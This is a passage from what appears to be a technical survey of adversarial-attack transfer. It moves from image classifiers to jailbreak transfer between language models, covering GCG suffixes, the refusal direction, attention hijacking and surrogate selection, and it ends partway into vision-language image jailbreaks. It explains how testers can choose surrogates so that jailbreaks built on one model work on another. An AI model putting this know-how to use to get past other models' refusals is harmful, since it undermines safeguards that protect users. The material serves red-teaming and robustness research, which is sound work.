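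That share is usually small. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, both with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. That corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, close to a right angle. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and a random direction in a space that large typically has a cosine of only about 0.018 with the gradient. A transferred attack can succeed with 14% of the white-box effect because white-box attacks usually have far more effect than they need.

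Demontis and colleagues' third measure is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies when they retrain the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only because of one particular training sample. Testers can use this variation to measure the problem that the overfitting explanation describes.

They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell 8s from 9s, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of most types, mainly by changing how strongly training penalized complicated solutions. The surrogates and targets learned from different images. On average, attacks built on the simpler surrogates transferred better, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training images. Among targets, the complex versions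 had larger gradients and were easier to fool. Gradient alignment correlated with how close a transferred attack came to a white-box attack's success. Tests on Android malware detectors confirmed the main results.

Gradient size is useful only for comparing models of the same type. In the digit experiment, one of the logistic regression models had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. A tester with only black-box access can't measure the target's gradients, so of the three measures only the variability of the surrogate's loss is available before a strict transfer test.

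### Robust and non-robust features

Gradient alignment describes how similar two models are, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models should be similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the similarity comes from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps, so different classifiers learn many of the same faint patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns fools them all.

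Their definitions use two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
- It is robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each image, so that $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
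- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the worst perturbation destroys or reverses the correlation.

For example, suppose one feature has an average correlation of 0.8 with the label, and an attacker can lower that correlation by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because its correlation stays at 0.7 or above. A second feature has a correlation of 0.3, which the attacker can lower by 0.5. Its correlation then becomes −0.2, so a classifier that relies on it gets evidence for the wrong class.

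Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. The first was meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until both images produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted picture the training image's label. Because they had chosen the starting picture without regard to the label, only patterns that the adversarially trained network used should have predicted the label. As a control, they built another set the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

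| Training set and method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of length 0.25 | Accuracy, attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images with the robust network's features, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images with the ordinary network's features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

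Ordinary training produced a moderately robust classifier once the fragile patterns were removed from the training images, so much of the fragility comes from the data. The classifier was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the gap partly to differences between the new images and real photographs.

### Learning from images that look mislabeled

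In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class, and then relabeled the image to match. They made one training set by picking the wrong class at random and another by always using the next class in the list. To a person, both sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine broad groups of animals.

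| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class, on perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list, on perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random labels, a frog's visible shape appears equally often with every label, so a classifier can predict the label only from the added perturbation. If the perturbation were meaningless noise that exploited a flaw in one network, learning to recognize it would not help the new classifier with real photographs. The new classifier did well on them, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the class.

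The next-class version is a harder test because the visible shapes are misleading. Suppose every frog has the label "horse" and a perturbation toward "horse". A classifier could learn either that frog shapes mean "horse" or that the faint patterns typical of horses mean "horse". Only the second rule gives the right answer on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the faint patterns. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations, the rates were 5.8% for the correct labels and 65.5% for the shifted ones. Those perturbations contained few useful non-robust features, so the new classifier learned the misleading shapes.

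To predict transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a next-class set made with ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from this set, as measured by accuracy on real photographs. The same held for targeted attacks. Five architectures is a small sample, and some may resemble ResNet-50 in ways that affect both results. But measuring how well an architecture learns from the set doesn't require attacking the target, so a tester who knows the target's architecture could do it in advance.

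### Objections to the features account

*Distill* published a discussion of the work in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues responded to several of its points. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and found that a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore just flaws in a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragility can have other causes, and point out that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer also lacked useful features. I think they are right about transfer, but the title of their paper is too strong.

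Gabriel Goh raised two further objections. The first was that the perturbations in the random-label experiment might include traces of robust features, and Goh showed that a classifier could get a little accuracy from these alone. Such traces can't easily explain the next-class result, because there the robust features mostly point to the wrong class. The second was that the definitions are too loose. A robust, useful pattern added to a non-robust, meaningless one would count as a useful non-robust feature, even though the non-robust part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definitions allow this, but reply that classifiers could not have learned so much from perturbations of that kind.

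Ang Li and colleagues later argued, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), that non-robust features help classifiers that learn from labels but are of little use under other kinds of training. On this view, the features are shortcuts that one training method favors. This weakens the claim that they are real properties of the objects in the pictures, but the explanation of transfer still holds as long as the surrogate and the target learned the same shortcuts. If Li and colleagues are right, attacks may transfer less well between models trained in very different ways.

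Two recent theories start from the altered image instead of the models. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an attack as a search for images that are both close to the original and probable under the surrogate's distribution for the wrong class. Transfer is poor if those images are improbable under the target's distribution for that class. Loosening the definition of "close" to include other images of the same object improved transfer, but the overall rate remained relatively low.

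*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) assumes an ideal classifier that responds only to what an image means, and treats real classifiers as approximations of it. Under further assumptions, it gives a lower bound on the rate of targeted transfer for images where the ideal classifier would favor the attacker's class. Nobody can observe the ideal classifier, so a tester can't use the bound to forecast a success rate. Both theories suggest that an attack transfers better if it adds real evidence for the wrong class.

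### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted attacks transfer better from surrogates with a small amount of adversarial training. Jiang and Chen varied the strength of that training and found that their untargeted attacks without input diversity also transferred best at a low strength.

One explanation is that light adversarial training stops the surrogate from relying on the most fragile features, so an attack has to change more robust features, which other classifiers are more likely to share. With heavy adversarial training, the surrogate also stops using many features that ordinary targets still use, so the attack doesn't change them.

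Zhang and colleagues explain the peak by a trade-off between gradient similarity, which is the same cosine that Demontis and colleagues used, and smoothness. A model is smooth if its gradient changes little as the image changes. They measure this by the largest curvature of the loss, averaged over images:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $\nabla_x^2 J$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother model. Smoothness matters because two gradients that agree at the original image may stop agreeing as the attack moves away from it. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer that rises with both properties.

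Their measurements show why a little adversarial training is best. As the training budget grows from zero, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling, so the gain outweighs the loss only at first. They attribute the loss of similarity to training the surrogate on altered images, which an ordinary target is not trained on.

To test this, they trained surrogates with other methods that alter the data, and with methods that encourage smoothness directly. The table gives average untargeted success on four targets with a budget of 8/255, calculated from their results. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels. The Jacobian penalty discourages outputs that change rapidly with the pixels, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) favors weights that can change slightly without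 raising the loss much.

| How they trained the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81% | 27% |
| Heavy CutMix | 19% | 8% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| Jacobian penalty | 94% | 70% |
| SAM | 97% | 52% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 98% | 77% |

CutMix made surrogates far worse, although developers use it to improve accuracy. A tester who downloads the most accurate version of a classifier may therefore get a poor surrogate. CutMix lowered the cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.036, while SAM raised it to 0.196 and SAM with the Jacobian penalty to 0.219.

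Smoothness alone doesn't determine the ranking. The Jacobian penalty produced smoother models than SAM, but attacks built on SAM models transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. This qualifies Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer simple, strongly regularized surrogates. The results also show that a good surrogate doesn't need adversarial training. They don't rule out the robust-features explanation, though, because penalizing rapid changes in the output can itself make a model more robust.

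In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers to study how adversarial training affects transfer. They argue that evaluations of robust models should also measure how well attacks built on them work against other models. A developer who publishes a robust classifier may protect its users but also give attackers a better surrogate.

### What a tester can measure beforehand

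Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly four measurements correlated with transfer success across their surrogates. They did this separately for eight targets and three perturbation budgets, so the results below are ranges. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measurement | Correlation with transfer success | Requires the target's gradients? |
|---|---|---|
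| Surrogate's accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | No |
| Attack's success on the surrogate | −0.16 to 0.20 | No |
| Surrogate's smoothness | 0.41 to 0.77 | No |
| Gradient similarity | 0.59 to 0.92 | Yes |

Smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Adding the other two measurements raised this only slightly. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately used accurate surrogates and a strong attack, so neither accuracy nor success on the surrogate could vary much. A surrogate with poor accuracy, or an attack that often fails on it, could still ruin a test. They also judged the fit on the same results they used to fit these relationships, so predictions for new models would probably be less accurate.

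How well each measurement predicts transfer depends on the size of the perturbation. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between transfer and gradient similarity fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while its correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Any perturbation has to start in the right direction, and a larger one needs that direction to stay right over a greater distance.

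Gradient similarity alone can be a misleading predictor of transfer. In one comparison, the target was a VGG-16 trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. The gradients of a surrogate also trained with Mixup had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target's, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate. Yet attacks built on the Mixup surrogate succeeded less often, 54% of the time compared with 69%. Copying the target's training method did help when the target had strong adversarial training, raising success from 22% to 70%.

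The larger problem is that the best predictor requires gradients that a black-box tester doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing surrogates with one another instead. Their reasoning is that angles obey the triangle inequality, so a surrogate close to many other models should also be fairly close to an unknown target. But the inequality guarantees very little at the angles typical of separately trained networks. If one surrogate is 60 degrees from a second, and the second is 82 degrees from the target, the first could be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees from the target. Their comparisons between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are better evidence for the method, since SAM also improved similarity between those two architectures.

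A tester can also use a public model as a stand-in for the target. Gradient similarity is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack, so it suits a first ranking of many surrogates. The tester can then measure transfer directly for the few that remain. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable measure, which divides the change in a model's output under a transferred attack by the change under a white-box attack on the same model. A ratio near 1 means that little is lost in transfer. Unlike the raw success rate, the ratio accounts for how fragile the stand-in is.

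Either approach works only as well as the surrogate resembles the target. Mao and colleagues' study of commercial image services found no strong link between how well attacks transfer and whether the surrogate used adversarial training or data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, partly because light and heavy adversarial training have opposite effects, which an average could hide. Until someone tests these predictors on hosted services while varying the training strength separately, testers should use them to choose which surrogates to try first, not to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

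## Predicting transfer between language models

For image classifiers, the best predictor of transfer is how closely two models' gradients agree on the same image. That comparison is awkward for text because gradients depend on each model's vocabulary and poorly predict the effect of changing a token. Researchers have therefore compared activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token.

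Angell, Brinkmann and He asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models whose activations arrange prompts in similar ways. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal-related direction in the activations along which an effective suffix moves a harmful request.

### How alike two models are

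Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, and had a judge model score the responses. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. The jailbreaks came from an existing collection, so the "surrogate" in each pair is the model on which the researchers measured a jailbreak's strength, not one used to develop it.

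Activations from two models don't match up number by number, because the lists differ in length and no entry in one corresponds to any entry in the other. The researchers compared neighborhoods instead. They gave both models the same $n$ harmless prompts and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token, in a layer at least halfway through the network. For each prompt $i$, they found the $k$ other prompts with the closest activations in model A, a set written $N_A(i)$, and did the same for model B. The similarity of the two models is the average share of neighbors that they have in common:

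$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the models agree on three neighbors on average, their similarity is 0.3. Values above 0.5 were rare. The measure works for models with different sizes and vocabularies, but it requires both models' activations, so a tester with only black-box access to the target can't compute it.

A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate helped predict its success on the target, and the prediction was better when the two models were more alike. Measuring strength properly takes several responses per prompt, because for nearly one prompt in five, the scores of ten responses ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

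In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, and the correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else, because models from the same family are usually more alike and may also share training data or have learned from one another.

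A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would arrange harmless prompts almost identically, even though only one would refuse. Angell replied that finding the correlation with harmless prompts makes the result stronger, because those prompts don't involve refusal. That is a fair defense of the finding, but the objection still matters for someone choosing a surrogate, because two models with a high similarity score can differ greatly in how well they refuse.

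The kind of jailbreak also mattered. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the 2026 version of the work, Angell and colleagues report that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. They suggest that ordinary language exploits what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. A simpler explanation is that some ciphers may fail to transfer because the target can't decode them. Angell gave an example in which the model only partly understood a disguised request and returned nothing useful.

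### Making one model imitate another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer, which correlations can't show, by changing the similarity directly. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions, while taking care to preserve the student's own refusals. They did this for three pairs from different families. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

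Transfer from the student to the imitated model increased in all three pairs, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new suffixes that the researchers built on the student. The student's training data included none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests, so the student can't have learned directly which requests that model refuses.

The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but weaker evidence that the increase comes from the similarity Angell and colleagues measured. Similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while transfer kept rising. They think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. Imitation could also have increased transfer by changing something else, such as the student's style of answering. They tried only three pairs, one training setup and one way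 of building new attacks.

The result seems to conflict with Meade and colleagues' experiment, in which a copy of Llama 2 learned to refuse like the original but was a poor surrogate for it. One of Angell and colleagues' controls may explain the difference. When one Llama model imitated another, their similarity hardly changed, probably because it was already about as high as imitation could make it. Meade and colleagues' copy started from the same base model as the original, so imitation could hardly make the two more similar.

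### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues studied GCG suffixes on four small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. A person who checked 2,000 of the responses agreed with the judge model 98.65% of the time.

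Their measurements depend on the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. It is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, taken at the last token and at one chosen layer:

$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. So the direction affects the model's behavior and is not merely correlated with it.

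Let $a_i$ be the activations for harmful request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activations for the same request followed by suffix $j$. Ball and colleagues used three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is $a_i \cdot r$, which measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is $\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot r - a_{ij} \cdot r$, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
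- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change that is left after removing the part along $r$:

$$\delta_{ij}^{\perp} = \left\lVert (a_{ij}-a_i) - \frac{(a_{ij}-a_i)\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r \right\rVert$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and $r = (1, 0)$. If a suffix moves a request from $(3, 1)$ to $(0.5, 3)$, the suffix push is 2.5 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

### Which suffixes transfer

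Ball and colleagues used these three quantities in a logistic regression to predict whether a suffix will work on a new request. The regression also accounts for the fact that some requests are easier to jailbreak and some suffixes are stronger for other reasons. In the table, a coefficient of $b$ means raising a quantity by one standard deviation, with the others at their averages, multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$. The last row gives the share of the variation that the three quantities and their interactions explain.

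| | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. A one-standard-deviation increase in it multiplies the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, success depends more on how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.

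Connectivity and push are linked, since the activation left after the suffix is $a_i \cdot r - \Delta_{ij}$. A negative coefficient for connectivity and a positive one for push therefore both indicate that a suffix usually works if little of the refusal signal remains. A request that starts with a strong signal may still end with a weak one, which may be why connectivity alone was a significant predictor only for Vicuna.

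On Llama 2, the coefficient for orthogonal shift falls from 2.54 when it is the only predictor to −0.28 when the regression also includes suffix push. Suffixes that change the activations a lot probably change them in every direction, and most of the benefit comes from the part of the change that opposes refusal.

The similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. Ball and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of requests, using either the model's own activations or a separate program that compares the meaning of sentences. Greater similarity slightly raised the chance of transfer on all four models, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation. Wertheizer and colleagues found much the same on Mistral, where the categories of the original and new requests made little difference. How far the search had lowered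 a suffix's loss also had little effect, which suggests that testers should measure a jailbreak's strength by the responses it gets rather than the loss its search reached.

Ball and colleagues also used their findings to change the attacks. Rewording a request to activate the refusal direction less made suffixes more likely to work, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). Rewarding suffix push during the search raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Suffix push is therefore much more useful for explaining which finished suffixes work than for finding new ones.

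### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but not back

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes, with coefficients of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity. So few suffixes from Qwen succeeded on Llama 3.2 that no coefficient in that regression was significant.

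Llama 3.2 is the harder of the two to jailbreak, so a suffix that works on it may be a stronger attack, just as the prompt injections that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked widely on other models. But Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so suffixes from almost any source might have worked on it. Either way, the similarity of the two models can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

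### How a suffix moves a request away from refusal

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) propose a mechanism for suffix push. Chat models insert a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. A part of the network called attention combines information from everything before these tokens into their activations. The researchers built 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

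When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those fixed tokens, nearly all of the successful jailbreaks failed. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last of these tokens as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed less and less in later layers. The suffixes that contributed most also worked on the most requests.

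If little information from the request reaches the point where the answer begins, the refusal signal there will be weak whatever the request was about, which would explain why the request's meaning has so little effect on transfer. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied transfer between requests within one model, and a suffix that dominates one model's attention may not dominate another's.

### Two correlations with opposite signs

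Wertheizer and colleagues measured transfer between models more directly. As groundwork for a defense called AnchorRep, they built GCG suffixes on 20 open models and tried them on 19, with 100 requests for each pair. They compared this with several measures of similarity, mainly centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, they arranged the activations for the same $n$ harmful prompts in a matrix $X$ with one row per prompt. The product $K = XX^{\top}$ then records how alike each pair of prompts is inside that model. After centering these tables to give $\tilde{K}_1$ and $\tilde{K}_2$, CKA measures how well they match:

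$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_1\tilde{K}_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_1\tilde{K}_1)\;\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_2\tilde{K}_2)}}$$

A value of 1 means the models arrange the prompts in the same way, and a value near 0 means the arrangements have little in common. The correlation analysis covered 13 models in three families: six related to Mistral, five similar to Llama, and the pair of Qwen and Yi. The table gives rank correlations between similarity and the transfer rate, averaged over both directions.

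| Similarity measure | Pairs in the same family | Pairs in different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Share of one model's activations that a linear map predicts from the other's | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Agreement on which pairs of prompts are far apart | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Agreement on how well harmful and harmless prompts separate | +0.57 | −0.30 |

More similar models share more jailbreaks if they belong to the same family, but between families the correlation is negative on every measure. Wertheizer and colleagues take the results within families as evidence that shared structure in the activations makes attacks transfer, but that explanation doesn't predict the negative correlation between families.

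How well the target model resists attacks explains much of both results. Some models resisted almost everything. Suffixes from any source worked on Llama 3 at most 1% of the time, but they worked on NeuralChat, a relative of Mistral, 60% to 82% of the time. The next table shows average transfer rates for the 13 models, calculated from the study's results and excluding attacks on the model that produced the suffix.

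| Target | Suffixes from the same family | Suffixes from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Six Mistral-type models | 48% | 44% |
| Five Llama-type models | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen and Yi | 17% | 10% |

The target's family mattered far more than whether the suffix came from that family. All 15 pairs of Mistral-type models had average rates of at least 29%, and none of the other 11 same-family pairs exceeded 19%. The Mistral-type models are also nearly identical by CKA, with values that round to 1.00, while values for Llama-type pairs go as low as 0.92. Even if similarity were unrelated to transfer within each group, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about 0.7.

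The same imbalance can make the correlation between similarity and transfer negative across families. The least similar pairs all contain a Mistral-type model, and their transfer rate averages 27% because those models are usually easy targets. Llama-type models are much more similar to Qwen and Yi, but all of these are fairly hard targets, and the average rate between them is 8%.

Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, another relative of Mistral, because its suffixes worked well on its relatives while theirs seldom worked on it. This made the first correlation look stronger. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation within families is +0.78. Hermes-2 closely resembles its relatives but resists their suffixes, which similarity fails to explain, so the lower figure is the better one to use.

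Similarity still seems to have some effect. Starling and OpenChat arrange the harmful prompts almost identically, and suffixes from Starling worked on OpenChat 73% of the time, compared with at most 57% for suffixes from any other model. Suffixes from OpenChat worked on Starling 78% of the time, compared with at most 58% for those from any other model. The target's general weakness can't explain these differences, because each comparison keeps the target fixed.

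Some attacks that appear to transfer to weak targets may succeed because the target would have complied anyway. A model that often complies without any attack, as Mistral did in Zhang and Wei's tests, will seem vulnerable to suffixes from every source. NeuralChat shows this pattern.

### What else differs between the studies

Angell and colleagues examined how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. This is mainly about which jailbreaks work, so it depends less on the target's strength than Wertheizer and colleagues' count of successful jailbreaks. Jailbreaks can have the same order of effectiveness on two models even if they succeed ten times as often on one of them, and you couldn't see that from a total.

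The similarity measures also give different results. Mistral and Gemma score 100%, after rounding, on the linear-map measure, which tests how well their activations predict each other. They score only 43% on the measure of whether the same prompts are far apart in both models. Angell thought the nearest-neighbor measure was no better or worse than CKA, but had done little to compare it with alternatives. The choice of measure is probably not the main reason for the reversal, since all four of Wertheizer and colleagues' measures changed sign, but it could still change which surrogate looks best.

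The attacks also differed. Wertheizer and colleagues used only GCG suffixes, whereas many of Angell and colleagues' jailbreaks were in ordinary language. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports an extreme case, in which language models were attacked by changing their activations directly rather than their text. These attacks jailbroke the models they were built on but did not transfer. Two models may arrange prompts alike but use different coordinates, just as two maps of a city can show the same distances but have north pointing in different directions. A change in activations that moves one model away from refusal may therefore be meaningless in the other. Text avoids this problem because each model converts the same words into its own coordinates. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that attacks on activations transfer only between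 models whose internal geometries correlate.

A tester can use similarity to the target to choose among surrogates, but shouldn't use it to estimate how often the attacks will succeed. A study of whether similarity predicts transfer should compare surrogates against the same target, then repeat the comparison for many targets. Pooling the pairs mixes the effect of similarity with the strength of the targets.

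### Is refusal a fragile but useful feature?

The refusal direction fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful but non-robust feature quite well. Let the label be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let the feature be $f(x) = a(x) \cdot r$. Its average on harmful requests exceeds its average on harmless ones by

$$(\bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot r = \lVert r \rVert^2$$

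This is always positive, so the feature is useful by construction, at least for the requests that define it. It is also fragile if the attacker is allowed to add a short string, because the most successful suffixes in Ball and colleagues' study greatly reduced it without changing the request.

The comparison is weaker on what the attack adds to the input. Ilyas and colleagues showed, using relabeled images, that perturbations add real evidence for the wrong class. Nobody in these studies ran the equivalent test on text, which would involve training a model on requests with suffixes and checking whether it learned anything about harmless requests. If Ben-Tov and colleagues are right, it might learn very little, because their suffixes seem to drown out the evidence that a request is harmful rather than add evidence that it is harmless.

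The two kinds of feature also have different origins. Non-robust image features come from the photographs themselves, whereas developers add refusal late in training, using similar methods. All four of Ball and colleagues' models learned from examples of good responses, and all but Vicuna also had reinforcement learning or training on comparisons between responses. Models might therefore share a weakness because their developers taught refusal in the same way, and teaching it differently could remove the weakness. Non-robust image features are harder to remedy, because a classifier that ignores them loses some accuracy.

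Angell and colleagues reject this explanation in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, concluding that transfer comes from the way models represent prompts in general and is not a byproduct of safety training. The imitation experiment supports this conclusion, since imitating harmless answers was enough to increase transfer. It's also plausible that a model learns from its original training text to recognize harmful requests, and that safety training only connects this recognition to a refusal. But all 20 models had already been through safety training, so the study can't show how much that training contributes to transfer.

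*One Leak Away* reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations could predict which jailbreaks would transfer to fine-tuned versions of that model. The predictions were correct about 75% of the time for versions that the classifiers had not seen. The weakness was evidently there before the fine-tuning, but the starting model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had already had safety training, so the weakness could have come from either pretraining or safety training.

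Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 had the same base model as the original but no training on comparisons between responses. It was much easier to break, which is a reason to think that safety training matters. To test whether transfer depends more on the base model or on safety training, researchers could give several base models the same safety training, give one base model several kinds of safety training, and see which group shares more jailbreaks.

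## Testing models that take both images and text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An attacker can slightly alter an image's pixels, as they would to fool a classifier, but can also use the altered image to jailbreak the model, as they would a chatbot. The evidence on whether these image attacks transfer between models seems to conflict, although attacks on classifiers do transfer, as do some text jailbreaks. In one large study, image jailbreaks almost never worked on a second model, while in another study, altered photographs usually made GPT-4o describe objects that weren't there.

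### How a picture reaches the language model

Many open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, usually a small network, converts each list into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes these vectors together with the vectors for the user's words.

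The encoder often comes from CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP summarizes a whole picture in one vector, called an embedding, and training moves that embedding close to the embedding of the matching caption. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that are already trained. The projector starts from random weights, and developers train it on pictures paired with text, often together with the language model.

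### Image jailbreaks that almost never transferred

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built themselves. They looked for a single image that would make a model answer many harmful requests. They started from random noise or an ordinary photograph and adjusted the pixels, without limiting how much they could change, to make a set of harmful answers more probable. Claude 3 Opus then judged whether the model's answers were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

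Across 30 surrogate models, every image jailbroke the model it was built on, typically within 500 optimization steps. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. An image built on an ensemble of eight models jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as an image built on one, but failed on every model outside the ensemble.

The exceptions all involved models that were almost the same:

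- Four models started from identical weights, and three of them had extra training data. An image built on the first scored about 87.5% there. On the other three it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
- An image built on a model after one pass through its training data worked less and less well as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
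- When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight very similar models at once, the image scored close to the maximum on most held-out relatives.

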